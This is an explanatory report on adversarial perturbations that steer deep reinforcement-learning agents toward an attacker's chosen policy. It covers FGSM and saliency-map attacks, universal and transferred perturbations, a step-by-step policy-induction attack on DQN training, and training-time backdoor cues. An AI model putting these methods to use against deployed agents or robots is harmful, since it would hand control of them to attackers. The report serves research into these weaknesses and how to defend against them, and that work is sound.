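# Black-box, transferable and universal perturbations that make an AI agent follow an attacker's policy

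## What does it mean to make an agent follow a policy that an attacker chose?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. The result is a policy, a rule that turns what the agent perceives into an action. Nowadays the policy is usually a neural network. A well-known weakness of neural networks is that small, carefully computed changes to the input can change the output, which for an agent is its next action. Much of the research on this weakness measures how far an attacker can reduce an agent's performance. A smaller body of work studies whether the attacker can choose a second policy, the target policy, and make the trained agent (the victim) follow it by altering only what the victim perceives. In the harder and more realistic version of this problem, the attacker has no access to the victim's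 network and no time to compute anything during the attack.

### The agent loop and the deep Q-network

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained agents to play seven Atari 2600 games from the screen image alone, a setup now commonly used to test these attacks. At each time step, the agent receives an image and picks one of the legal actions (between 4 and 18, depending on the game). The emulator, the program that runs the game, then updates its internal state and the score, and produces the next image. The change in score is the reward. The agent is trained to maximize the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards, each shrunk by a factor γ for every step of delay.

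An action value, written Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking action a in situation s and playing well from then on. An agent that knew these values exactly could play well by always taking the action with the largest value. Mnih and colleagues trained a convolutional network, called the deep Q-network or DQN, to estimate them. It has one output per action, so a single pass yields all the values, and the policy is to take the action with the largest output. In their evaluations the agent also acted at random 5% of the time, so even a perfect attack could not dictate every action of an agent run that way. The attacks also work on agents that output a probability for each action instead of a value, such as those trained with the A3C algorithm.

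The raw screen is 210 × 160 colour pixels, refreshed 60 times a second. Preprocessing turns it grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84 × 84. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that one still image does not show which way a ball is moving, so the network's input is a stack of the last four processed frames, or 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. The agent chooses a new action only on every fourth frame and repeats the old one in between. (In Space Invaders it was every third frame, because with every fourth the blinking lasers disappeared.) At normal game speed, choosing on every fourth frame means 15 decisions a second, or about 67 milliseconds for each.

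Papers in this literature use the word "state" for at least three things. Here the observation is what arrives from the sensors at one moment, a single frame in the Atari case, and the state is the network's full input, the stack of four frames. The emulator also holds internal information, such as the true position of the ball, which an attack on observations does not directly change. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for robots. The physical situation sₜ produces an observation oₜ = h(sₜ), the attacker adds a bounded change δₜ, and the policy acts on oₜ + δₜ. The next physical situation then depends on the real sₜ and the policy's action. In the Atari case, the attacker can therefore move the paddle only by getting the victim to move it.

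### Adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to change a model's output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says that in 2013 two groups independently discovered a gradient-based method for finding such inputs. NIST calls an attack targeted if the attacker chooses the output and untargeted if any wrong output will do. The attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, called the budget.

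The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, is about the simplest recipe there is. Let x be the network's input, a the action that the network currently favours, and L(x, a) a loss: a number that grows as the network's probability for a falls. DQN puts out values and not probabilities, but a softmax function converts one into the other, and Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use exactly that conversion. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The untargeted form of FGSM is

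x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, a))

Every pixel moves by its full allowance, up or down, whichever raises the loss. For the targeted form, the attacker puts in the desired action a* and goes downhill:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, a*))

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) explain in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* why an attack can use only the gradient's sign and ignore its size. For small changes, the loss changes by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of the change to each pixel times the gradient there. If the only rule is that no pixel may move by more than ε, each term is largest when its pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. With tens of thousands of pixels, that sum can be large even when every entry is tiny.

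Both formulas need a gradient, and computing one requires a network's weights. A white-box attacker has the victim's weights, but a black-box attacker has to compute the gradient on a surrogate network and hope that the perturbation transfers to the victim.

### Four aims, from easy to hard

The least ambitious aim is to lower the victim's score, which nearly any disruption will do. In Pong, the DQN of Mnih and colleagues averaged 20 points, while a player choosing actions at random averaged −20.4. An attack that only scrambles the agent's choices could therefore lower its score by about 40 points without controlling what it does, so a collapsed score is poor evidence of control. Even occasional disruption can be enough. The strategically timed attack of Lin and colleagues intervenes only when the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions exceeds a threshold, for example when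 the ball is close to the paddle. On five Atari games, it reduced the agents' reward as much as an attack at every step did, with a quarter of the interventions.

Forcing a specific action at a specific moment is harder than causing any wrong action, because every other wrong action counts as a failure. This is a targeted adversarial example, as used against image classifiers, with actions in place of labels. Lin and colleagues used it as a component of their attack, pushing the agent from its most preferred action to its least preferred at the moments they picked.

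An attacker may also want to lure the agent to a particular place, such as steering a car into a particular obstacle. Lin and colleagues call their version the enchanting attack. They train a video model to predict future frames from a sequence of actions. They then sample 2,000 candidate sequences, keep the 400 whose predicted endings are closest to the desired one, refit the sampling distribution and repeat. They take the first action of the best sequence, craft a perturbation that makes the agent perform it, observe the game's new state and plan again. The agents reached the target state more than 70% of the time. These 2017 experiments used small agents and computed a new perturbation at every step.

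At the top of the scale is the subject of this report, a whole target policy. Write π for the victim's policy and π* for the attacker's. The attacker wants a perturbation δₜ at every step such that

π(sₜ + δₜ) = π*(sₜ)

for as long as the episode lasts. An enchanting attacker has slack, because many routes lead to the same place and a missed step only means a new plan. A target policy prescribes the action in every state, including those where the victim's own preference is strongest. In one respect, though, the attacker's job gets easier. No planning is left to do at run time, since the target policy already supplies the action for whatever situation comes up, and where it happens to agree with the victim the attacker can do nothing at all. (There is also a variant, policy induction, in which the attacker interferes while the victim is still learning, so that the target policy ends up in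 the victim's own weights.)

Some real attacks fall between these levels. Fan and colleagues perturb the sensors of robot controllers to cause as many safety violations as possible. This goal is more specific than lowering the robot's task reward, which can stay high while the robot breaks safety rules, but it does not specify any particular behaviour.

### What the attacker has to work with

"Black-box" loosely describes only what the attacker does not know about the victim. An attacker may also have a channel to the victim's observations, write access to data already inside it, or time, but having one of these, or knowledge of the victim, does not imply having the others.

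The term "black-box" covers attackers with different knowledge and access, so success under one set of conditions is weak evidence of success under another. Demontis and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge into the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. Their black-box attacker knows only the input features and may not query the model, whereas NIST's may submit inputs and read the outputs. One black-box attack on agents in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) requires access to the environment in which the victim trained, which is much easier to get for Pong than for a warehouse robot. Fan and colleagues' attacker never queries the victim, but it has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour for each victim and an environment matching the task in which to practise.

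A channel is a way of getting the perturbation to the victim. An attacker with access to the cable between camera and computer might change every pixel, while another might only be able to put a sticker on a road sign. Most experiments assume access close to the first kind. In Fan and colleagues' set-up, the attacker reads each clean observation, computes a change to every number in it, and delivers the result to the policy. An attacker can also change an input without reading it. FGSM needs the current input to compute a perturbation, but a perturbation prepared in advance can be added to an input that nobody has looked at. An attacker with a target policy still has to know which action that policy would take, which normally requires seeing something of the situation.

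Write access is the ability to change data after it has entered the victim, such as the older frames in DQN's stack. Saying that an attack perturbs "the input" doesn't specify whether it needs this ability. An attacker at the camera can alter only the newest of the four frames. The other three still carry any perturbations chosen for the previous three decisions. If the attacker wanted "left" then and wants "right" now, the old perturbations may work against the new one. An attacker with write access can change all 28,224 numbers in the stack for every decision. But someone who can edit a running program's memory may have simpler options than adversarial pixels, such as overwriting the action itself.

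The attacker also has little time. If the victim makes a decision every 67 milliseconds, a perturbation that takes a second to compute arrives about 15 decisions late. FGSM needs one gradient, Fan and colleagues' method takes 25 gradient steps through three networks at every control step, and the enchanting attack runs a video model on thousands of action sequences. Applying a perturbation computed in advance takes only one addition.

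### A linear policy worked through

The main ideas of this field already appear in a policy simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a policy reads one frame of 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and has two actions, left and right. It computes a score for each and takes the higher. Both scores are linear in the pixels, so their difference is too:

d(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₀₅₆x₇₀₅₆ + b

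The agent goes left if d is positive and right otherwise. The distance of d from zero is the margin. Suppose the weights w have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the attacker's budget is ε = 0.01. This budget is about two and a half of the 255 steps between black and white, too small a change for anyone looking at the screen to notice.

To force "right", the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative one by 0.01. Each pixel then lowers d by 0.01 times the size of its weight, so d falls by

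7,056 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.71

This is FGSM, because the gradient of d is w and the attacker used its sign. With only two actions, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, because the only wrong action is the one the attacker wants.

Random noise of the same strength, where a coin flip decides whether each pixel goes up or down, has a much smaller effect because the contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights are equal in size, the typical shift is √7,056 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0084, which is 84 times smaller. An agent can therefore withstand heavy random noise but still be misled by a much fainter adversarial pattern. The ratio between the two shifts grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

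The attacker did not need to know x to find this pattern, because the gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere. The pattern lowers d by 0.71 on every frame of the game and flips the decision wherever the victim would have gone left with a margin below 0.71, so it is a universal perturbation. Its negative pushes the victim toward left in the same way. An attacker who has both patterns and knows which action is wanted can steer the victim by adding the matching one, which is the idea behind per-action masks.

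An attacker who does not have w can build the perturbation on a surrogate model instead. Suppose the surrogate's weights agree in sign with the victim's on 60% of the pixels, and that this agreement is unrelated to the size of the weights. The perturbation then pushes the victim the right way on 60% of the pixels and the wrong way on 40%, so the net effect is 20% of the full 0.71 shift, or about 0.14. This is still about 17 times what random noise achieves. The attacker could recover the full 0.71 by raising ε to 0.05, but the pattern would be more visible. At 50% agreement the net effect is zero, and below 50% the perturbation pushes the victim the wrong way overall.

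Demontis and colleagues derive a general result for budgets that limit the overall (Euclidean) length of the perturbation. To a first approximation, a transferred attack's effect is the white-box effect multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. In the example, the weights are of equal size, so the cosine is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which gives the same 20%.

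### Where real networks depart from this picture

In a deep network the gradient changes from input to input, so there is no single w to exploit. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, measured how closely image classifiers of the time resembled the linear case. For many images, they computed the shortest route across the decision boundary. These routes would all be parallel in a linear two-way classifier. In the network they examined, the routes pointed in different directions, but most lay close to a shared subspace with few dimensions. At the same overall strength, a random perturbation changed the label on 10% of images, a random one from within that subspace (of 100 dimensions) on nearly 38%, and one optimised to be universal on 85%. The flatness of the boundary may also explain less than the linear example suggests. The survey *Advances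 in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes later theoretical work that attributes universal perturbations to shared directions along which the decision boundary curves strongly.

Those percentages count any change of label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that their perturbations moved most images into a few dominant labels, which the procedure had found without being given a target. Such perturbations are enough to cause errors, but not to make an agent take a chosen action, such as turning left. A network that is easy to push towards one action with a fixed pattern may be hard to push towards another. Having more than two actions makes this harder even in the linear case, because a single pattern must then raise the wanted action's score above the scores of all the others, of which there can be up to 17.

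Transfer is similarly uneven. The universal perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built on the network VGG-19 changed the label on 78% of images for that network and on 54% to 74% for five others. One built on GoogLeNet changed 79% on GoogLeNet itself but only 39% to 46% on other networks. According to Demontis and colleagues, simpler surrogates tend to produce attacks that transfer better because their loss varies less with the particular data they were trained on. Extra computation on the surrogate may not help. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) reports that the gradients of surrogate and victim are often poorly aligned, and that they may diverge further after the first few steps of an iterative attack.

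The fixed range of pixel values also limits the attack. On a game screen with a mostly black background, about half of the linear recipe's changes to the background would do nothing, because black pixels cannot get darker.

Whether a shift of 0.71 is large depends on the margins, which vary over a game. In Lin and colleagues' Pong example, the agent hardly preferred one action to another when the ball was far away, and changing its move then made no difference to the reward. When the ball was about to arrive, the agent strongly preferred "up", and a perturbation that turned this into "down" made it lose the point. So the easiest actions to force tend to matter least. An attacker could match the target policy on a large share of time steps and still fail at the few where its difference from the agent's own policy matters most.

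## How did the first policy-induction attack work?

The first published attack of this kind targeted agents that were still learning. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, proposed perturbing a DQN's observations during training so that it would learn the attacker's policy. They called this policy induction and designed it for an attacker without the victim's weights. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still presents it as a standard way of attacking observations. However, the original experiments were small and support a weaker claim than the name "policy induction" suggests.

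### What the attacker knows and can change

The attacker knows the type and format of the victim's inputs, the victim's reward function, and roughly how often the victim updates its target network (a part of DQN training explained below). The attacker does not know the weights or the exact architecture, but it can guess the architecture, since a program that reads images probably uses a convolutional network. If the reward function is secret, Behzadan and Munir suggest estimating it with inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function from an agent's behaviour.

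The attacker also sees each state, action, reward and next state that passes between the victim and the game. It can change any pixel, within a set limit, but not the score. It has to make the change before the victim receives the image, for example by acting faster than the victim samples its input or by delaying the image. For physical systems, Behzadan and Munir imagine an attacker who rearranges objects or lights up certain areas with a laser pointer. In their experiment, however, the attacker changes pixels in all four frames of the stack. If the stacks overlap, as they do in a standard DQN, this requires write access, which a laser pointer does not provide.

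*The Faults in Our π*s*, a later survey by Behzadan and Munir (2018), describes the same attacker as also knowing the victim's architecture and training algorithm. This fits the experiments better, because none is reported to use a surrogate with a different architecture from the victim's.

### The attack cycle

The attack exploits the way a DQN learns. After each action, the victim stores a record (s, a, r, s′) of the state, its action, the reward and the next state. It keeps these records in a replay memory and trains on random batches of them. For each record it computes the number

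y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′)

and adjusts its weights to bring Q(s, a) closer to y. Here Q̂ is the target network, an older copy of the victim's own network that the training program refreshes at fixed intervals. (The "target" is the number y that the network learns towards, and has nothing to do with the attacker's target policy.) The reward r comes from the game, but the value of s′ is the victim's own estimate, which it reads off the image of s′. The attacker can alter that image.

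Preparation takes place before the victim starts to learn. The attacker trains a DQN of its own on a reward function of its choosing, which yields the target policy π*. It also sets up a surrogate DQN, with its own target network and random initial weights. Then, at every step of the victim's training, the attacker goes through the following cycle:

1. It observes s, a, r and s′ before the victim sees s′.
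2. It looks up the action π*(s′) that the target policy would take next.
3. It computes a perturbation δ for which the surrogate's target network gives that action the highest value at s′ + δ.
4. It trains the surrogate on the perturbed record, using the DQN update.
5. It passes s′ + δ to the victim.

If the game ends at s′, the attacker does not perturb the image. At fixed intervals, the attacker copies the surrogate's weights into the surrogate's target network, so it needs to know roughly how often the victim does the same. The attacker has to keep training the surrogate because the victim's network keeps changing.

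### The saliency-map method

Step 3 can use any method for making targeted adversarial examples. Behzadan and Munir tried FGSM and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA). *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced JSMA for image classifiers. FGSM makes a small change to every pixel, while JSMA makes larger changes to only a few.

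JSMA computes, for every pixel and every output of the network, how fast the output changes as the pixel gets brighter. A pixel is useful if brightening it raises the target output and lowers the sum of all the others. The algorithm scores useful pixels by multiplying the sizes of these two effects, changes the highest-scoring ones, then repeats the process. It stops when the network gives the target output or when it has changed as many pixels as the attacker allows.

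Few single pixels both raise the wanted output and lower the others, so JSMA picks pixels in pairs. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel raises the wanted output at a rate of 5 but also raises the others at a rate of 0.1. A second pixel lowers the others at a rate of 6 but also lowers the wanted output at a rate of 0.5. Together, they raise the wanted output at a rate of 4.5 and lower the others at a rate of 5.9.

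On a network that read handwritten digits, JSMA produced the attacker's chosen wrong digit 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784. Each image took less than a second. Like FGSM, JSMA needs a network's weights, and this attack uses the surrogate's. JSMA limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes, so its perturbations can be easy to see. In one version of the digit experiments, it set every chosen pixel to full brightness.

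### Why perturbed training data corrupts what the victim learns

Suppose the ball in Pong is heading for the top of the screen, and the victim's target network values the actions in the next state s′ at 0.6 for "up", 0.2 for "stand" and 0.1 for "down". Nobody has scored, so r = 0, and with γ = 0.99 the correct training value is y = 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. The attacker wants the victim to move down, so it adds a perturbation to the image of s′ that raises "down" to 0.7 and lowers "up" to 0.3. This changes y to 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693, and the victim learns to overvalue its previous action. It then acts on the same perturbed image, moves down and misses the ball. The replay memory stores these experiences, and training may reuse them many times.

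Once an agent has finished training, its weights are fixed, so a perturbation affects only the decisions the agent makes while the perturbation is in its input. An attacker who targets a trained agent, for example with the later method CopyCAT, must therefore keep perturbing the input for as long as they want control. An attack during training can in principle stop once the victim has learned the wrong behavior.

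This explains how the attack does damage, but not why the victim would end up with the attacker's policy in particular. Behzadan and Munir argue that if the perturbed states minimise the training error for a certain action, the victim's policy moves towards that action. But y depends only on the size of the largest value, not on which action has it, and the update changes the value of the action the victim has just taken, not the one the attacker wants next. Ranking the wanted action first therefore does not determine whether the victim overvalues or undervalues its previous action. In the example, the perturbation could equally have put "down" at 0.2 and the other two actions at 0.1. "Down" would still come first, but y would fall to 0.198 and the victim would undervalue its previous action.

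The unaltered score also makes the attack harder. When the victim moves down and loses the point, it receives a true reward of −1 and learns that "down" is a bad choice for that perturbed image. The attacker then needs a new perturbation to get the same action again. That perturbation is most likely to work on the victim if the surrogate has learned the same thing at the same time.

The attack also cannot steer the agent much early in training, because a DQN starts by choosing actions at random and does so less often as it learns. Behzadan and Munir acknowledge that their attack relies on this decline, and they suggest a possible defence in which the agent explores more again when its performance drops.

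### The Pong experiments

The victim played a version of Pong written in Python against a simple computer opponent. It had three actions (up, down and stand) and received the screen eight times a second, in stacks of four 80 × 80 frames. After 1.5 million training steps (about 16 hours), it won only 51% of the time, and it needed two weeks to get above 80%.

The first experiment was white-box and tested whether perturbations could change the network's choice at all. At regular intervals during training, Behzadan and Munir copied the victim's network and took 100 random observations from its replay memory. For each observation, they tried to induce a random action other than the network's preferred one. JSMA succeeded every time throughout training. FGSM, with a fixed limit on perturbation size, had a success rate that fell by about one percentage point per 100,000 observations during training.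 Perhaps the network's preferences grew stronger as it learned, making them harder to overturn within that limit, but the experiment did not test this.

The second experiment tested whether the perturbations transfer between networks. Behzadan and Munir trained another network of similar architecture on the same replay memory and gave it the perturbed images from the first experiment. More than 70% of the perturbations, from both methods, "also affect the second network".

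The third experiment tested the full attack. The attacker's reward was the game score with its sign reversed, so the target policy was to lose. A surrogate DQN trained on the victim's observations, and JSMA used it to compute a perturbation at every step. A graph of the results shows that the attacked agent's reward quickly fell below an unattacked agent's, and that the attacked agent kept losing until the experiment ended.

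### Did the victim learn the attacker's policy?

The transfer figure is hard to interpret because Behzadan and Munir do not define "affect". For each perturbation, the three possible actions were the network's original choice, the intended action and a third that was neither. If "affect" means that the second network changed its action, and it was equally likely to change to either of the other two, about 35% of the perturbations produced the intended action. The true figure could be much higher or lower. They also do not report how often the two networks chose different actions on clean images, so some of the 70% may be differences that existed without the perturbation. In their 2018 survey, they describe the same result more strongly, saying that more than 70% of the perturbations were transferable.

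The second network also had the advantage of a similar architecture and the same stored experience. The shared experience fits the threat model, in which the attacker watches every step of the victim's training, but it limits what we can conclude about an attacker who has to gather data elsewhere.

The choice of target policy is a bigger problem. Random play already loses nearly every point in Pong, so a falling reward curve cannot show whether the agent learned to lose or failed to learn anything. Measuring how often the agent's actions matched the target policy's could have distinguished the two. So could a target policy with a recognisable style, such as winning while staying in the top half of the screen whenever possible. A comparison with random or untargeted perturbations of the same size would also have helped. Behzadan and Munir reported none of these, and they called the work preliminary.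 In their survey, they nevertheless describe the outcome as an "always-losing policy" that the attacker induced in about as many steps as normal training takes.

They also did not test whether the victim kept losing once the perturbations stopped. If the victim recovered, the attack would have no advantage over misleading an agent that had already finished training. Behzadan and Munir (2017) came closest to testing this later the same year, in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*. They attacked agents that had nearly finished learning Pong or Breakout, then let them play undisturbed. Agents that had received perturbations on 80% or 100% of their observations still played very badly. At 20% or 40%, the agents got worse for a while, recovered under attack, and then played almost as well as unattacked agents. Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery begins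 once the replay memory holds enough perturbed records for the agent to learn from. These results show that the damage can outlast the attack, but the attacks were white-box and untargeted, with no target policy for the agents to learn.

*Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) repeated the black-box attack on three Atari games. It used FGSM with a budget of 1/255 and again started the attack when the agents had nearly finished learning. Ordinary DQNs got worse in all three games, while agents with random noise in their weights held up better. The study has the same gap as the earlier one because its evidence again consists of performance curves.

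### Later attacks on training

Other researchers have since induced chosen policies during training by changing more than pixels. In *Spiking Pitch Black*, Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022) altered the training environment itself, without knowing the victim's learning algorithm or how the environment worked. In a mountainous grid world, they changed the elevation so that the agent would learn to walk along the border instead of taking the best route. They measured the share of relevant states in which the agent took the attacker's action. Victims using two common algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, learned the attacker's policy within 500 episodes, but this required changing between 40% and 54% of the terrain settings. In a moon-landing simulator, Xu and colleagues used wind to teach agents to hover near a flag instead of landing. The DQN agent and one trained with PPO, another widely used algorithm,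 still hovered in the normal environment afterwards. The 2017 attack was not tested for this kind of persistence.

An attacker can also falsify rewards. Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, falsified both the rewards and the next states that a Q-learning agent received in a small maze, and the agent learned the attacker's route. Their attacker knows which states can follow which, but not how likely each move is to succeed. Lu, Lai and Xu (2025) point out in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* that a victim that suspects a fixed falsification might be able to work backwards and undo it. They propose falsifying at random instead, for example by shuffling the states in an order drawn before training. However, their attack aims to reduce the victim's reward, not to install a chosen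 policy.

Perturbing only the training images has worked for the narrower goal of making an agent take a chosen action in response to a chosen cue. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) studies such cues on a physical mobile robot, with an attacker who can alter a small fraction of the camera images used in training but not the rewards or the other sensors. *Execute Order 66* (2022), by Foley, Goldstein and colleagues, attacked agents that play Atari games. They computed perturbations so that the victim's normal weight update would also teach it the unwanted action. In Seaquest, they changed a quarter of the training data by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. This raised the probability of "left" at one chosen moment from 0.1% to 93%, and of "down" from 0.05% to 66%. They needed the victim's weights to compute these perturbations. When they used a different agent's weights instead,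 the attack on Breakout failed for all four actions, even though they had perturbed every training image.

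## Do perturbations built on a surrogate work on the real victim?

Perturbations built on a surrogate often lower a trained agent's score. There is much less evidence that they make the agent take the action the attacker wanted, mostly because few experiments on agents have measured this. The experiments also favor the attacker, because the victim has finished learning and the attacker can train surrogates on the victim's own task, often in the same environment.

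### Transfer between game-playing agents

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, 2017) ran one of the earliest tests. They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three algorithms (DQN, A3C and TRPO), and perturbed every frame with untargeted FGSM. They compared two black-box attackers with a white-box baseline. The first black-box attacker knew the victim's architecture, algorithm and training settings but not its random seed, which fixes the starting weights, so it computed perturbations on another agent trained in the same way. The second did not know the algorithm either, and used an agent trained with a different one.

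The perturbations did less damage when the attacker knew less about the victim. Training the surrogate from a different seed weakened the attack, and using a different algorithm weakened it further, although the score still fell considerably in most games, especially with larger budgets. Huang, Papernot and colleagues measured only the score, which they plotted against budget, and gave no overall figure for how much of the effect was lost.

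A drop in reward is also hard to interpret without a random-noise baseline. In the black-box experiments of *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019), FGSM and its multi-step version PGD did not lower rewards significantly more than random noise did. The choice of game affected the results more than the choice of attack method. A perturbation with an overall length of 0.8 was enough to make an agent fail at Pong, whereas Space Invaders required at least 4.0.

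Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, did include that comparison. She computed a perturbation from one random moment of one game, then added it unchanged to every input in a different game played by a different agent. She set its strength at a level where random noise lowered the agents' scores by at most 8% of the gap between their normal score and their score when always choosing the worst action. Perturbations from one method, which changes relatively few pixels, lowered scores by between 31% and 99% of that gap across six games. With a second method, the loss was 97% in Pong but only about 2% in Bank Heist and Time Pilot.

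Korkmaz also tested the perturbations on agents trained on adversarial examples to make them more robust, again measuring lost reward. Under a perturbation from an ordinary agent playing the same game, these agents lost 40% of the gap in Road Runner, 76% in Bank Heist and all of it in Pong. Transfer between agents is therefore not just the result of adding noise, but it varies a lot with the game and the method.

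### Robots and intrusion detectors

In behaviour cloning, a robot learns by imitating recorded demonstrations instead of seeking reward. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tested universal perturbations on policies from five behaviour-cloning algorithms. The tasks were Lift (picking up a block), Can (moving a can into a bin) and Square (fitting a square nut onto a peg). They prepared each perturbation on one policy, then applied it to the others.

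Among victims that normally succeeded at least half the time, the strongest black-box transfers reduced success by 88% on Lift, 99% on Can and 100% on Square. These figures are for the best pairings of surrogate and victim, so an attacker who doesn't know which surrogate suits the victim should expect a smaller reduction. Policies that compute their action indirectly, such as Diffusion Policy, resisted attack better than those that output it directly, and harder tasks were easier to disrupt.

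Kalra and colleagues measured task success, not whether the robot made a movement the attacker had chosen. A task like Square is easy to disrupt, because an arm that drifts slightly off the peg fails whether or not an attacker steered it away.

Transfer has also worked against reinforcement-learning agents that look for attacks in network traffic. In *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026), universal perturbations built on one detector also caused detectors with other architectures to miss attacks. The metric was the share of malicious traffic that the detector let through, which is what the attacker wants to increase. But if a detector only decides between "malicious" and "normal", there is one wrong answer, so an untargeted attack on malicious traffic achieves the same thing as a targeted one. When an agent has more actions to choose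 from, an untargeted attack may cause a wrong action that isn't the one the attacker wants.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes poor transfer to overfitting, meaning that the perturbation exploits features of the surrogate that the victim does not share. Its black-box experiments, which measured reward, are a weak test of this explanation. In two of the tables, the competing methods' black-box averages are the same as their white-box averages, which, taken at face value, means those methods lost nothing in transfer.

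Image classification offers clearer evidence. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many attacks on the same 1,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, fooled ResNet-50 itself on 49.2% of images and another network, VGG-16, on 54.6%. Taking ten smaller steps fitted the perturbations more closely to the surrogate. This raised the success rate on ResNet-50 to 99.6% but lowered it to 36.5% on VGG-16, and from 11.9% to 7.5% on a vision transformer, a quite different type of network.

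This kind of overfitting can be partly corrected. One method Wang and colleagues tested uses gradients from slightly altered copies of the image and carries some of each step's direction into the next. It still fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, and the success rate rose to 70.8% on VGG-16 and 31.9% on the transformer. In all of these figures, any wrong label counts as a success.

How the surrogate was trained may also affect how well perturbations transfer. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning with others trained by supervised learning. Untargeted perturbations built on the supervised networks pushed the accuracy of most victims below 10%, while those built on the reinforcement-learning networks left every victim above 40%. Perturbations from supervised surrogates also worked on the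 reinforcement-learning networks, reducing their accuracy to about 8%. If this holds for agents, an attacker might do better with a surrogate trained to imitate the victim's actions than with one trained by reinforcement learning. However, these experiments used small networks that classified small images.

### Why it is harder to transfer a chosen action

A network divides all possible inputs into regions, one or more for each action. An untargeted perturbation only has to push the input out of its current region. A targeted perturbation has to move the input into a region for the chosen action, and that region can be in a different place in the victim than in the surrogate.

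Suppose a surrogate and a victim both score the actions in Pong at 2.0 for "up", 1.6 for "stand" and 1.0 for "down". The attacker wants the victim to move down and finds a perturbation that, on the surrogate, lowers the score for "up" by 0.8 and raises the score for "down" by 0.8. The surrogate's scores become 1.2, 1.6 and 1.8, so it moves down. On the victim, the same perturbation lowers "up" by 0.5 and raises "down" by only 0.2. The victim's scores become 1.5, 1.6 and 1.2, so it stands still. The perturbation changed the victim's action, which is enough for an untargeted attack, but it did not make the victim move down.

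*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared untargeted and targeted perturbations on five image classifiers, three of them ResNets. The test used 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly, each paired with a target label far from the true one. Untargeted perturbations built on one network fooled another on 61% to 95% of the images. Targeted perturbations worked every time on the network they were built on, but only 0% to 4% of them produced the target label on another network. Making the perturbations stronger did not help.

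To see why, Liu and colleagues changed a photograph of an anemone fish step by step in two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random one, and recorded each network's label at every point. The boundary of the "anemone fish" region lay in nearly the same place for all five networks. Further out the labels differed, even among the three ResNets. A perturbation that moves an image out of the correct region on one network will therefore usually do so on the others, but each network may then give the image a different label. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) gives a similar explanation, that networks represent each class in similar ways but arrange the classes differently.

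The same maps may explain why targeted fast-gradient attacks, which take a single step, mostly failed even on the network that supplied the gradient. No network's map contained more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so for most target labels, no step of any length in the gradient's direction would have worked.

Transfer is still possible even though the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, with cosines close to zero. By the approximation of Demontis and colleagues, a cosine of exactly zero means no transferred effect. But an image of 224 × 224 colour pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and a random direction in a space that large typically has a cosine of only about 0.003 with the gradient. A perturbation with a cosine of 0.02 would therefore have about eight times the effect of random noise, although 0.02 would look like zero on most graphs. This could be enough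 to cross a nearby boundary but not to reach a particular region beyond it.

An agent has far fewer actions than these classifiers have labels, which makes targeting easier but also makes accidental success more common. A perturbation that changes the victim's action at random will produce the intended one half the time when there are three actions, and about 6% of the time when there are 18. An attack shows control only to the extent that it beats this rate. Behzadan and Munir's 70% transfer figure can't be compared with this rate, because it doesn't count intended actions.

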